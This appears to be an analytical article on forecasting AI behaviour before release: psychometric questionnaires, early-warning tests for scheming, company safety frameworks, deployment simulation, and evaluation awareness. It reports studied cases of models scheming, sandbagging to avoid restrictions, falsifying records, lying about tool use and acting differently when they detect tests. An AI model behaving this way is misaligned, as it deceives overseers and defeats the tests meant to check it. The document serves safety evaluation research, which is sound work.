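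### Asking a model how it will behave

Questionnaires are the easiest behavioural test to run. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 language models' questionnaire answers with their subsequent behaviour in four tasks. The tasks measured risk-taking (in a card game), sycophancy (going along with other people's wrong opinions), honesty about confidence, and implicit bias.

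The researchers compared two kinds of questionnaire. The Big Five is a standard personality test that asks about broad traits, such as whether someone is cautious. The other, based on a psychological theory, the Theory of Planned Behavior, asks about a specific action, such as whether the model intends to turn over cards carefully in this game. The model answered both in the same conversation as the task, so it could see its answers while it acted.

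The specific questions had an average correlation of 0.40 with behaviour across risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty, which is similar to the figure for people. The most predictive personality traits reached only 0.06 to 0.07. On implicit bias the correlation was −0.59, so a model tended to give more stereotyped answers when it had stated a stronger intention to avoid bias. The average correlation across all four tasks also differed widely between models. It was 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku and −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A developer could not know in advance whether a new model's stated intentions would predict better or worse behaviour.

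Kocielnik and colleagues calculated these correlations within each model, from about 54 runs with different settings and wordings, so the correlations do not show that questionnaires can rank models by danger. Suppose one model takes 10% to 20% of the risky options and another takes 50% to 60%, but both give the same range of answers about how careful they intend to be. Each model's answers could perfectly predict how its own risk-taking varies between runs, yet the questionnaire would not reveal that the second model takes far more risks.

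Users who ask a model for help do not usually give it a questionnaire in the same conversation. When Kocielnik and colleagues put the questions and the task in separate conversations, the link between the models' answers and their behaviour remained for implicit bias and to some extent for honesty, but collapsed for sycophancy. Telling the models to adopt a persona made their answers more consistent between conversations but did not make their behaviour match those answers.

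Sycophancy did not repeat from one conversation to the next under matched settings, whereas implicit bias repeated almost perfectly. A questionnaire cannot predict behaviour that changes this much with context, and neither could a single short test of that behaviour. To see whether a result holds, developers can repeat the test in new conversations with different wording before they treat it as a forecast.

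## Early-warning tests for dangerous abilities

Safety benchmarks measure what a model does now, but developers also worry about abilities it may not have yet, such as carrying out a cyberattack without human help or deceiving the people who oversee it. An early-warning test measures a simpler ability that researchers expect to appear before the dangerous one. If the test works, developers have time to prepare safeguards.

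The argument for these tests has four steps:

1. A dangerous ability depends on simpler ones.
2. The simpler abilities appear first, early enough to leave time to respond.
3. A test can detect the simpler abilities.
4. So a model that cannot do the simpler tasks is not yet dangerous, and will not become dangerous before the next test.

A model schemes when it covertly pursues a goal that conflicts with what its developers or users want. According to *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (Meinke, 2025), a model can scheme only if it pursues goals, understands its own situation, and concludes that deception would serve its goal. If this is right, a model that cannot understand its own situation cannot scheme, so developers can first test for that understanding, which is a simpler ability than scheming.

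### How companies use the argument

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) follows this argument closely. It defines critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Before the first external release of a new frontier model, the company runs early-warning tests and compares the results with an alert threshold. The threshold should flag any model that might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. The framework calls the gap between the alert threshold and the critical level the safety buffer. The company considers the risk of release acceptable if a model reaches neither a critical level nor any of the lower levels that the company tracks.

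If a model sets off an alert but still seems far from the critical level, Google DeepMind may move the alert threshold. This makes sense if the original threshold was too low, but anyone who later checks how well the alerts worked would need a record of the original thresholds.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines High and Critical levels of ability in biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. OpenAI runs automated tests of proxies for these abilities and sets an "indicative threshold" for each test in advance. If a model stays below the thresholds, an internal advisory group may conclude that it lacks the ability and recommend no further action. These tests mainly estimate what a model can do now, so they depend less on abilities appearing in a particular order. OpenAI treats every result as a lower bound, because better tools or prompts may reveal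 more ability later.

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. It still used the Critical level in November, when it gave GPT-6 Cyber that rating, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. But OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) now puts more weight on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) and on layered containment and monitoring.

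Anthropic has moved further from fixed thresholds. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the release of a model whose abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. The current version (2026) centres on Risk Reports and provides for outside reviewers. AiNews' *Anthropic revises AI safety policy* reports that preset thresholds had left Anthropic in a "zone of ambiguity", without the clear signals it had hoped for.

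### Objections to each step

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, doubt that each dangerous ability has simpler components that evaluators can identify and measure. Models learn from different data and in different ways than people do, so they may not need the steps that a human expert would. For example, a language model also trained on genetic data might spot biological threats that people miss.

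The simpler ability might also appear too late to give a useful warning. A breakthrough in training could produce both abilities at once. Even if the simpler one comes first, the gap may be shorter than the time between tests. Suppose it appears when training compute reaches 1.1 units and the dangerous one at 2.2. A developer who tests at 1 unit finds nothing, and by the next test, at 4 units, the model is already dangerous. An extra test at 2 units would have found the simpler ability shortly before the dangerous one appeared. Improvements after the main training run could also take a model from the simpler ability to the dangerous one without another large run.

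The objection to the third step has the clearest evidence. On CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting security flaws, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of one common type of flaw. When researchers on another project gave the same model better tools and procedures, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. A model might also learn a missing skill from information in its instructions, or deliberately do badly because it recognises the test. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that a test can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one.

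When a dangerous ability appears without warning, developers worried about people misusing the model can still test it thoroughly after training and decide not to release it. But if the model itself might act against its developers, the danger could begin during training or internal use, before any pre-release test.

These objections show that early-warning tests cannot guarantee safety, but not how often the tests fail. A test that missed one dangerous model in ten could still predict danger far better than size does. To measure the failure rate, researchers have to compare past warnings with what later models could do.

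### Apollo Research's retrospective check

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, made such a comparison with its own tests. In May 2024 it designed early-warning tests for scheming, which it used to assess GPT-4o. Some measured how well a model could reason about itself while doing a task (self-reasoning), and others how well it could keep track of what someone else knows (theory of mind). In December 2024 Apollo published tests of scheming itself. Apollo's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) reports the results of running both sets on 22 models, with each test run 100 times per model.

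Each test had an easy, a medium and a hard version, which differed in how much help the model received.

| Ability | Example task | Easy version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reasoning | Write an email containing a word that a filter scrambles | Explains the filter and names the file that lists blocked words | No hint |
| Theory of mind | Order supplies for a party without letting the user learn the baby's sex | Asks the model to give nothing away and delete all traces | Says only that it should be a surprise |
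| Scheming | Pursue an assigned goal that turns out to conflict with the developers' goals | Suggests copying itself elsewhere if necessary | Tells the model to achieve its goal at all costs |

Apollo first checked the difficulty levels. On the early-warning tests, 75.9% of tasks had lower scores in the medium version than in the easy one, and 8.3% had higher scores. For scheming, the figures were 55.3% and 7.9%. Ties were much more common between the medium and hard versions because many models scored zero on both.

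It then looked for a pair of thresholds that would have worked as an alarm. A miss is a model that scores below the alarm threshold on the early-warning tests but above the danger threshold on the scheming tests. Suppose the alarm threshold is 30%, the danger threshold is 10%, and a model gets past the filter in 10 of 100 runs and keeps the surprise in 30 of 100. Its average of 20% is too low to trigger the alarm, so it counts as a miss if it schemes in 15 of 100 runs. Lowering the alarm threshold to 20% would catch this model but might also flag models that scheme less.

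Apollo tried a grid of ten alarm thresholds and ten danger thresholds at each level of difficulty. Some pairs produced few misses, but often only because the danger threshold was so high that hardly any model could reach it. One such rule was that no model below 32% on the early-warning tests scored above 85% on scheming. (Apollo wrote "above" for both figures, but the rule makes sense as an alarm only if the first is "below".) Many of the more useful pairs, in which the danger threshold was no higher than the alarm, produced misses. Apollo judged the error rates unacceptable for high-risk decisions.

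The early-warning scores also explained little of the variation in scheming scores. The easy versions were somewhat useful predictors, while the hard ones were uninformative or misleading. Apollo's explanation is that the hard tasks often depended on one unexpected insight. In the email task, the model has to notice that something is changing its output, which almost never happens in normal use. Very capable models often did not check, and scored zero. A test that most models fail completely can't rank those models.

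The easy scheming test includes instructions for much of what the model has to do, so the easy versions may have predicted better partly because both easy tests reward following detailed hints. If so, the link between them is weaker evidence about whether a model would scheme without prompting.

### What the tests add to general capability

The early-warning scores had a correlation of 0.816 with a published index of general capability. The scheming scores had a correlation of 0.412 with it, which was not statistically significant. If the calculation included all 22 models, that correlation falls just short of significance, and a standard 95% interval runs from about zero to 0.71. The result is therefore weak evidence that scheming is unrelated to capability.

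General capability closely follows training compute, so a test that mostly measures capability may add little to a forecast based on size. If the early-warning tests were linked to scheming only through general capability, they would still correlate with scheming at about 0.34 (their 0.816 correlation with capability times capability's 0.412 correlation with scheming), but they would add nothing to a forecast based on capability. If their actual correlation with scheming were 0.5, adding them to the capability index would raise the share of variation explained from 17% to 25%. Apollo did not report a model that combined the early-warning scores with general capability, so its check cannot show whether the tests improve on capability alone.

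The outcome was also another test rather than harm in use, and that test may not measure scheming well. In Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, the Oxford researcher Harry Mayne argues that scheming requires a model to act of its own accord, which is hard to establish when the prompt pushes it towards a goal. *Scheming evals mislead in both directions* warns against reporting a single score, because automated measures make errors that people can find only by reading the full records of the runs.

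Apollo Research acknowledges that its scheming tests mix ability with propensity (how inclined a model is to scheme), so a test of ability alone might predict their results poorly even if it worked as intended. Developers can also change propensity late in training. In Apollo's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming*, the released version of Claude Opus 4 schemed significantly less than an early version. A test of simpler abilities might well have given the two versions similar scores.

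Apollo describes its check as a research note, less rigorous than a published paper, and says both sets of tests could be much better. Its result applies to one small set of tests, and other early-warning tests may work better. But Apollo was working in hindsight, and a real forecast would have done worse because nobody in May 2024 could have known which scheming tasks the early scores would predict best. Apollo recommends measuring the dangerous ability directly wherever possible, and asks other evaluators to check their own tests in the same way.

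### Forecasts from earlier and smaller models

A direct test can't measure an ability that no model has yet, but researchers can try to extrapolate from existing models. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of doing this, using 38 models and six benchmarks of general ability. Each method was fitted to older models and used to predict the scores of newer ones. The table gives the typical error (root mean square), in percentage points, when predicting a new model's benchmark score from one fact about it.

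| What forecasters know about the new model | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Its scores on other benchmarks, combined into one | 6.8 |
| Its rating from users who compare pairs of answers | 8.0 |
| Training compute | 10.2 |
| Release date | 14.6 |

Testing a model therefore gave better predictions than knowing its size or age, at least when the outcome was another benchmark score. Pimpale and colleagues did not combine the four facts, so the table doesn't show how much predictive value testing adds.

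To forecast models that did not exist yet, they used two equations:

general capability = *c* × release date + *d*

benchmark score = σ(*e* × general capability + *f*)

They estimated the four constants from existing models. For the best models of each period, this method had a typical error of 8.2 points when it measured general capability by combined benchmark scores and 9.5 points when it used user ratings. Predicting directly from release date had a typical error of 12.5 points. Information from earlier tests therefore made the forecasts more accurate without any testing of the new model.

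Pimpale and colleagues then used the version with user ratings to forecast scores for January 2026. On Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, they predicted 55% for models with simple tools and 66% for models with the best available tools. On RE-Bench, which measures AI research engineering, they predicted 0.73, where 1 matches human experts. They expected models to reach expert level around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. A company could hardly use such a wide range to decide when its safeguards must be ready.

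The errors of 8 to 10 points are also a poor guide to the accuracy of long-range forecasts, because some of the test periods lasted only two months. The choice of tools could matter more than the forecasting method. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the tasks on a software benchmark with the researchers' simple tools, and 62% with the best public ones. The forecasts also did not account for models that improve by computing longer on each answer.

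Another approach is to train small models on the dangerous task itself. Fine-tuning can make an ability appear in weaker models than usual, and researchers use this pattern to predict when the ability will appear without fine-tuning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, reports that this method could predict whether an ability would emerge in models trained with up to four times more compute. At the rate of growth that Heim and Koessler describe, that is about a year's notice. The survey also describes a model that used measurements from training to predict reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well without doing the intended task. Its AUC was 0.82, but it too predicted misbehaviour rather than harm.

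The most precise forecasts come from very small models. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 of them that differed only in their random starting point, so size could not predict any difference between them. The ability tested was induction, or continuing a pattern that appeared earlier in the text, which depends on a simpler mechanism that attends to the previous word. When this mechanism formed early in a run, induction nearly always appeared early too (rank correlation 0.977). The typical warning came 975 training steps ahead, about 15% of the run. Gradual improvements in the model's behaviour before induction appeared did not help predict when it would appear, which is a problem for early-warning tests that measure only behaviour.

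Howe then set the forecasting rule in advance and tested it on two new setups. The ability appeared within the predicted interval in all 10 runs on one setup and in 9 of 10 on the other. But halving the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each training step, made the warning period 2.27 times as long. A developer who changed the training method could misjudge how much time was left before the ability appeared.

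The simpler mechanism could also form without leading to induction. Howe built an artificial language in which attending to the previous word was useful in itself, then trained ten models that had no way to learn induction. The test gave a false alarm for all ten. Requiring early signs of the ability as well as the mechanism removed these false alarms, but Howe could design that rule because researchers already understood how induction works. They don't have a similar understanding of the mechanisms behind scheming.

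## Replaying real conversations with the new model

OpenAI has tried to predict how a new model will behave in use by giving it messages that people have already sent to an earlier model. This is more direct than most tests of language models, which use questions or tasks that evaluators wrote or selected. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* introduced the method in June 2026, and the research paper *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* gives the full results. The method's forecasts are rates, such as 16 bad replies per 100,000.

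### From an old conversation to a forecast

Suppose a ChatGPT user asked GPT-5.2 for a spreadsheet formula, received one, and then asked whether the model had tested it. To simulate GPT-5.4, the developer keeps the conversation up to that last question, deletes GPT-5.2's reply, and has GPT-5.4 write a new one. If GPT-5.4 claims to have run a test that it never ran, the reply counts as a case of lying about tools. The full procedure has five steps:

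1. Sample user messages at random from recent conversations, and keep each conversation up to and including the sampled message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to the real product.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the grader's instructions for each kind, and count the bad replies. Their share of all replies is the forecast.
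5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model, and compare the two rates.

Fixing the graders in advance stops the developer from adjusting them later to make the forecast look better. But if a grader misses half of all bad replies both before and after release, the forecast can match the observed rate even though both are half the true rate. OpenAI's grader was GPT-5 Thinking, from the same family as the models it graded. The company had validated its graders for earlier safety reports, but the study still measures how well simulation predicts a grader's verdicts, which may differ from a person's.

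The method also replaces only one reply, so it might miss a fault that develops over several exchanges with the new model. However, OpenAI found no meaningful improvement when it simulated more turns in preliminary experiments.

### Twenty kinds of misbehaviour in four releases

OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations with the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. All came from ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models. OpenAI left out ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding agent Codex, software that calls the models directly, and any conversation with an attached file. These exclusions remove many of the settings in which a model can act on files or business systems.

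The team tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern content, such as help with violent crime, unsafe replies about self-harm, or encouragement of a user's delusions. The other nine mostly concern honesty, such as inventing facts or claiming to have finished work. The categories range in severity from help with violent crime, which could readily cause serious harm, to needless requests for confirmation, which could not. The team counted replies but did not follow what users did with them.

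The team preregistered its forecasts and hypotheses for GPT-5.4, filing them publicly before looking at the outcomes. It filed the first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. It then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team inspected the results. The main findings use these later forecasts. The analyses of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were entirely retrospective.

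OpenAI compared the simulation with two forecasts that take less work. One used Challenging Prompts, a collection of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. These prompts cover only nine of the content categories. OpenAI uses them in its published safety reports and still cited results on challenging real requests when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The other forecast assumed that the previous model's rate would not change. A developer that already monitors its products can make this forecast without testing the new model, so it serves as the simple proxy here.

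### Whether a fault becomes more or less common

In the nine categories that Challenging Prompts cover, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of them (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Across all 27 combinations of category and release, including those with small changes, the simulation was right in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16. The previous model's rate, used as a forecast, always implies no change, so it can't predict direction.

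Much of the gap between 92% and 54% comes from one category, extremism. It accounts for three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts. Every model had a 0% failure rate on the extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change, which the paper counts as wrong. Without extremism, the simulation scores 9 out of 10 and Challenging Prompts 7 out of 10. Still, the extremism results reveal a weakness in the prompts. Extremist replies in real use rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and the prompts could not detect this increase because every model passed them.

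Prompts taken from past failures can also make a new model look too safe, probably because developers have had time to fix those failures. GPT-5.4 failed none of the Challenging Prompts about non-violent crime, but 11.4 of every 100,000 of its real replies still fell into that category, only slightly fewer than for GPT-5.2.

The simulation is better suited to predicting whether a rate will rise or fall than to predicting the rate itself, because the team ran both the old and the new model through it. If simulated rates are always a third too low, the comparison still correctly shows which model has the higher rate, but the forecast of the new model's rate is a third too low.

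### Against the previous model's rate

OpenAI reports that the simulation's median error was a factor of 1.5. With a true rate of 10 bad replies per 100,000, for example, the forecast might be 15 or 6.7. The table gives some results for GPT-5.4, in bad replies per 100,000.

| Category | Simulation | GPT-5.2's real rate | Estimate from Challenging Prompts | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
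| Help with violent crime | 15.9 | 25.0 | 23.7 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 17.9 | 18.6 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 56.0 | 47.6 | 63.4 |
| Unsafe replies about self-harm | 5.5 | 5.1 | 4.5 | 3.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.9 | 7.2 | 6.6 | 12.3 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 4.6 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | None | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | None | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | None | 35.2 |

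The simulation's rates were too low in 8 of the 11 content categories, which is the more dangerous direction for a release decision.

It beat the estimates from Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories, and its average advantage was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047). Those estimates were a weak comparison, though, because the team converted test scores into rates by fitting a line for each category through only three points, one for each earlier model. The p-value was 0.13 for the forecasts filed before release and 0.006 for the revised ones, then rose to 0.047 when the team corrected an error in the baseline. The team made that correction after seeing the outcomes, so the paper does not treat the result as confirmation of its hypothesis.

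The simulation predicted better than the previous model's rate in 11 of 20 categories but no better on average (p = 0.66). The team measured error by log loss, which gives common faults more weight than rare ones, so a few categories largely determined the average. Compared with the previous model's rate, the simulation did best on lying about tools, where it correctly predicted a threefold rise, and worst on fabricated facts and calculator hacking. An earlier version of this comparison was more favourable to the simulation (p = 0.20) because someone had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7.

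The proxy does better when the rate is stable, because the simulation has errors of its own. Suppose simulated rates are always a third too low, and the old model's real rate was 60, so the proxy forecasts 60 for the new model. If the new model's real rate is also 60, the proxy is exactly right, while the simulation forecasts 40 and is off by a factor of 1.5. If the new rate is 180, the simulation forecasts 120 and is still off by a factor of 1.5, but the proxy is off by a factor of 3. In this example, the simulation is more accurate only when the real rate changes by more than a factor of 1.5. The GPT-5.4 results follow this pattern. The simulation had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, and in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less.

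A developer cannot use that split before release, because nobody knows then which rates will change. The developer can see where the simulation disagrees with the old rate. In the GPT-5.4 figures, the two differ by a factor of at least 1.5 in eight categories, and the simulation was closer to the actual rate in four of them. On this evidence, a forecast of a large change is worth investigating, but it is about as likely to be less accurate than the old rate as more accurate.

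The paper also reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and observed rates, on a logarithmic scale, across 60 combinations of category and release. The correlation is high mostly because some faults are always common and others always rare. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 when the simulation is used as the forecast and 0.87 when the previous model's rates are used instead.

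Comparing the forecast change in each category with the actual change better shows what the simulation adds to the old rate. For GPT-5.4, the correlation between the two changes is about 0.4 across all 20 categories and about 0.7 without calculator hacking. (Both changes start from the same old rate, which inflates these figures somewhat.) The simulation therefore seems to contain information that the old rate lacks, although it does not beat the old rate on its own.

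A developer could combine the two forecasts by multiplying the old model's real rate by the ratio of the new model's simulated rate to the old model's. For hate, the simulated rate rose from 14.3 for GPT-5.2 to 25.1 for GPT-5.4. Raising GPT-5.2's real rate of 17.8 by the same proportion gives 31.2, which is closer to the observed 39.0 than either forecast alone. In the nine categories with enough published figures, the combined forecast is off by a factor of about 1.4 on average, compared with 1.5 for the simulation and 1.6 for the old rate. This result comes from one release and was calculated after the real rates were known, so the method still has to be tested on the next release.

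### The largest miss

In calculator hacking, a fault that first appeared with GPT-5.1, the model uses its web browser tool as a calculator but behaves as though it had done a search. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the graders later found 35.2, about 21 times as many. A forecast that repeated GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have been too low by only a factor of 3.2.

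To find the source of such errors, OpenAI ran GPT-5.4 through two simulations, one with conversations from GPT-5.2's time and one with conversations from GPT-5.4's time. The simulations were otherwise the same, so comparing them shows how much error came from using older conversations. Comparing the second simulation with GPT-5.4's real rate shows how much came from the simulated environment, since both involve conversations from the same period.

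The environment caused most of the large errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The environment must therefore have made the forecast for calculator hacking at least eight times too low (21 divided by 2.5). OpenAI suspects the main cause was generating the simulated replies with different software from the real product's, and has since fixed this. Such a difference could easily affect a fault that depends on how a model uses its browser. Only later forecasts will show whether the fix works.

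Calculator hacking also provides the best evidence for step 3, the search for unlisted misbehaviour. A retrospective test showed that the automated audit would have found it before GPT-5.1's release. It was the only significant new kind of misalignment that OpenAI knew of in ChatGPT during the period. The method would therefore have found the fault in one release and then underestimated it 21-fold two releases later.

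For GPT-5.4, the team predicted that no new kind of misalignment would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies, and its audit of real conversations found none. At that rate, a new kind would appear 20 times on average in 700,000 replies, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. But this assumes that the audit would detect anything that occurs at least ten times, and finding one fairly common fault is weak evidence that it would.

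Even a perfect simulation would have some error, because what it tries to predict keeps changing. The typical category varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. OpenAI changes its models' standing instructions during a deployment, which may explain some of this variation. The team suggests sampling only the most recent conversations, which should reduce the error caused by changes in what users ask.

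### Forecasts from public conversations

Only OpenAI can sample ChatGPT's private conversations, and all the study's authors work there. As of October 2026, no other developer seems to have published a replication with its own users' conversations. Outside researchers can use public conversations instead. WildChat is a collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, when its creators gave people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 if they agreed to share their chats.

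OpenAI's team replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. The team also used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, and was right 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, examined these forecasts in more detail and added two more OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-5. The forecasts had a wide range of error, with 95% falling within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Replaying WildChat conversations reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to real use, although none of the original conversations could have contained it. This suggests that old conversations can expose a new model's own faults.

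The forecasts were worst for the six categories most closely tied to tools and longer tasks, including fabricated facts and false claims of finished work. Forecast errors in these categories were about 37 times larger than in the others. WildChat contains few conversations that involve tools or longer tasks. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

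Outside researchers also usually cannot see a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. Hiding this from the grader raised the average error for misalignment categories from 3.6 to 4.0 times. The error grew most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled, because a grader can hardly tell that a model was uncertain without seeing its reasoning.

Sheahan and Carroll then ranked 15 models from four companies by how often GPT-5.4 judged their WildChat replies to be misaligned. For the 11 models with published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios, the two rankings were almost identical (correlation 0.97). They suggest that ordinary conversations may reveal something that also governs behaviour when the stakes are high, or that Petri's overall score may mostly reflect ordinary faults. But newer models did better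 on both measures, and the comparison does not adjust for age, so release date alone might have produced much of the same ranking. GPT-5.4 may also have favoured models from OpenAI, its own developer. Using o3 as judge barely changed the order, but o3 is an OpenAI model too.

### Replaying the work of coding agents

Replaying a coding agent's work is harder, because the agent's next step depends on files, databases and websites that have changed since the original session. A developer cannot safely connect an untested agent to the live systems either, because it could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict, such as deleting a production database, as Replit's agent reportedly did.

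OpenAI used another language model to simulate the tools. When the agent runs a command, this model writes the output that the command would probably have produced. The team tried it on 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI employees. The simulator had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that date, a database of earlier commands and their outputs, and read-only connections to outside services.

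To measure realism, the team showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked which was real. GPT-5.4 picked the simulated one in 11.6% of comparisons without the extra information and 49.5% with all of it, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions with simulated tools, its misbehaviour rates were close to those in the real sessions.

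These results show how realistic the simulation is more than how accurate its forecasts are. The team made forecasts for GPT-5.5, which misbehaved more than GPT-5.4 in most categories of the simulation, but the paper has no later rates to compare them with. An AI company's employees may also use a coding agent quite differently than its customers do.

### Whether models recognise the replay as a test

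A new model might behave well in a replay because it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI measured this evaluation awareness by showing GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asking whether each came from real use or an evaluation.

| Source of the record | Share identified as an evaluation |
|---|---|
| Traditional tests | 98.9% to 100% |
| Real conversations | 5.4% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1% |

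The traditional tests included coding tasks, mathematics problems and scenarios designed to elicit scheming. GPT-5.2 often identified them as tests by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it misclassified as tests came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

A model that can identify a test when asked may not otherwise think about whether it is being tested, so OpenAI also searched the chain of thought for remarks about being tested. In the scenarios for scheming and for cheating on tasks, 1.2% to 26.8% of samples contained a remark about being in an alignment test, compared with 0.018% in real use. The rate in the simulation was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real use.

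A slightly lower rate of awareness of being tested does not necessarily mean a simulation is better. A commenter in the forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* wrote that models often mention being tested when a tool returns an error or a file changes unexpectedly, in both real use and simulations. The commenter thinks this explains why awareness was lower in the simulation than in real use when the tools were not simulated.

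Independent studies have found models worse at recognising tests than OpenAI's figures imply. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a study by the training programme LASR Labs and the UK AI Security Institute, asked 12 models to classify 746 records, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The AUC ranged from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Among the models tested from each company, the newest scored highest. Needham and colleagues (2025) had found AUCs of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agents' work. OpenAI's percentages correspond to an AUC of about 0.97, perhaps because its traditional tests had more obvious formats.

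Li and colleagues also found a possible problem with replays. Which model wrote the replies in a real conversation explained 11% of the variation in models' judgements of whether it was a test. Every model rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as the least test-like. When the researchers regenerated up to nine of the last messages with a different model, the original model's influence remained about as strong. Replacing a single reply, as OpenAI does, therefore leaves traces of the old model in the rest of the conversation. OpenAI's awareness test would not have revealed any effect of these traces, because GPT-5.2 replayed its own conversations. Li and colleagues did not measure whether the traces change how often a model misbehaves.

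*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes a way to find out which features let a model recognise a test. Researchers took tasks from the UK AI Security Institute's own sessions with a coding agent and reran them inside a test setup. If a model recognises the reruns as tests but not the original sessions, the setup must be responsible, because the tasks are the same.

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) looked for internal signs that a model distinguishes tests from real use, in 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. The signs grew stronger with size in a regular pattern. If larger models also act on the distinction more often, test results will be less reliable for the models that regulators worry about most. That would complicate any comparison of tests with simple proxies such as size.

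A model's answers are a poor guide to what it has registered internally. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six open models in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. In each model, a simple classifier applied to internal activity could tell test prompts from real ones with an AUC above 0.7. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test prompts contained no sign of awareness, and the prompts that produced the most test-like internal activity were hardly more likely to lead to a remark about testing. Counts based on such remarks, including OpenAI's, probably miss many cases.

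Developers have nonetheless reported more and more of these remarks recently. Anthropic found significantly more of them in Claude Sonnet 5 than in its earlier models. Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra mentioned much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol that it was being evaluated. According to Transformer, Apollo Research concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour in Apollo's tests were not substantial evidence either way about the model's alignment. Heidari and colleagues describe another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to give any assessment of a model for the same reason.

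It is less clear than these reactions suggest whether awareness of being tested makes models look safer than they are. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI tracked o3 through the part of its training that improves general ability. The share of alignment-test samples in which o3 mentioned being in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, though the training included no alignment tasks. Metagaming, the post's broader term for reasoning about graders and oversight, appeared alongside both good and bad behaviour. In a test of whether o3 would deliberately underperform to avoid restrictions, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% of samples between that stage and release, and underperformance rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. In a test that tempted o3 to falsify records, metagaming and falsification both fell sharply. OpenAI could not yet tell whether o3 had stopped thinking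 about oversight or had only stopped writing about it.

Researchers can test whether a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour by suppressing the internal activity associated with that awareness. When Anthropic did this to Claude Opus 4.6, the model became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse, with limited effects on other behaviour, according to a passage Zvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic gives two interpretations. The model may be more cooperative with misuse in real use than in tests, or suspicion of a test may be part of how it recognises a malicious request, in which case it would be just as suspicious of a real one. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes a similar result for that model, with little effect on deception or power-seeking.

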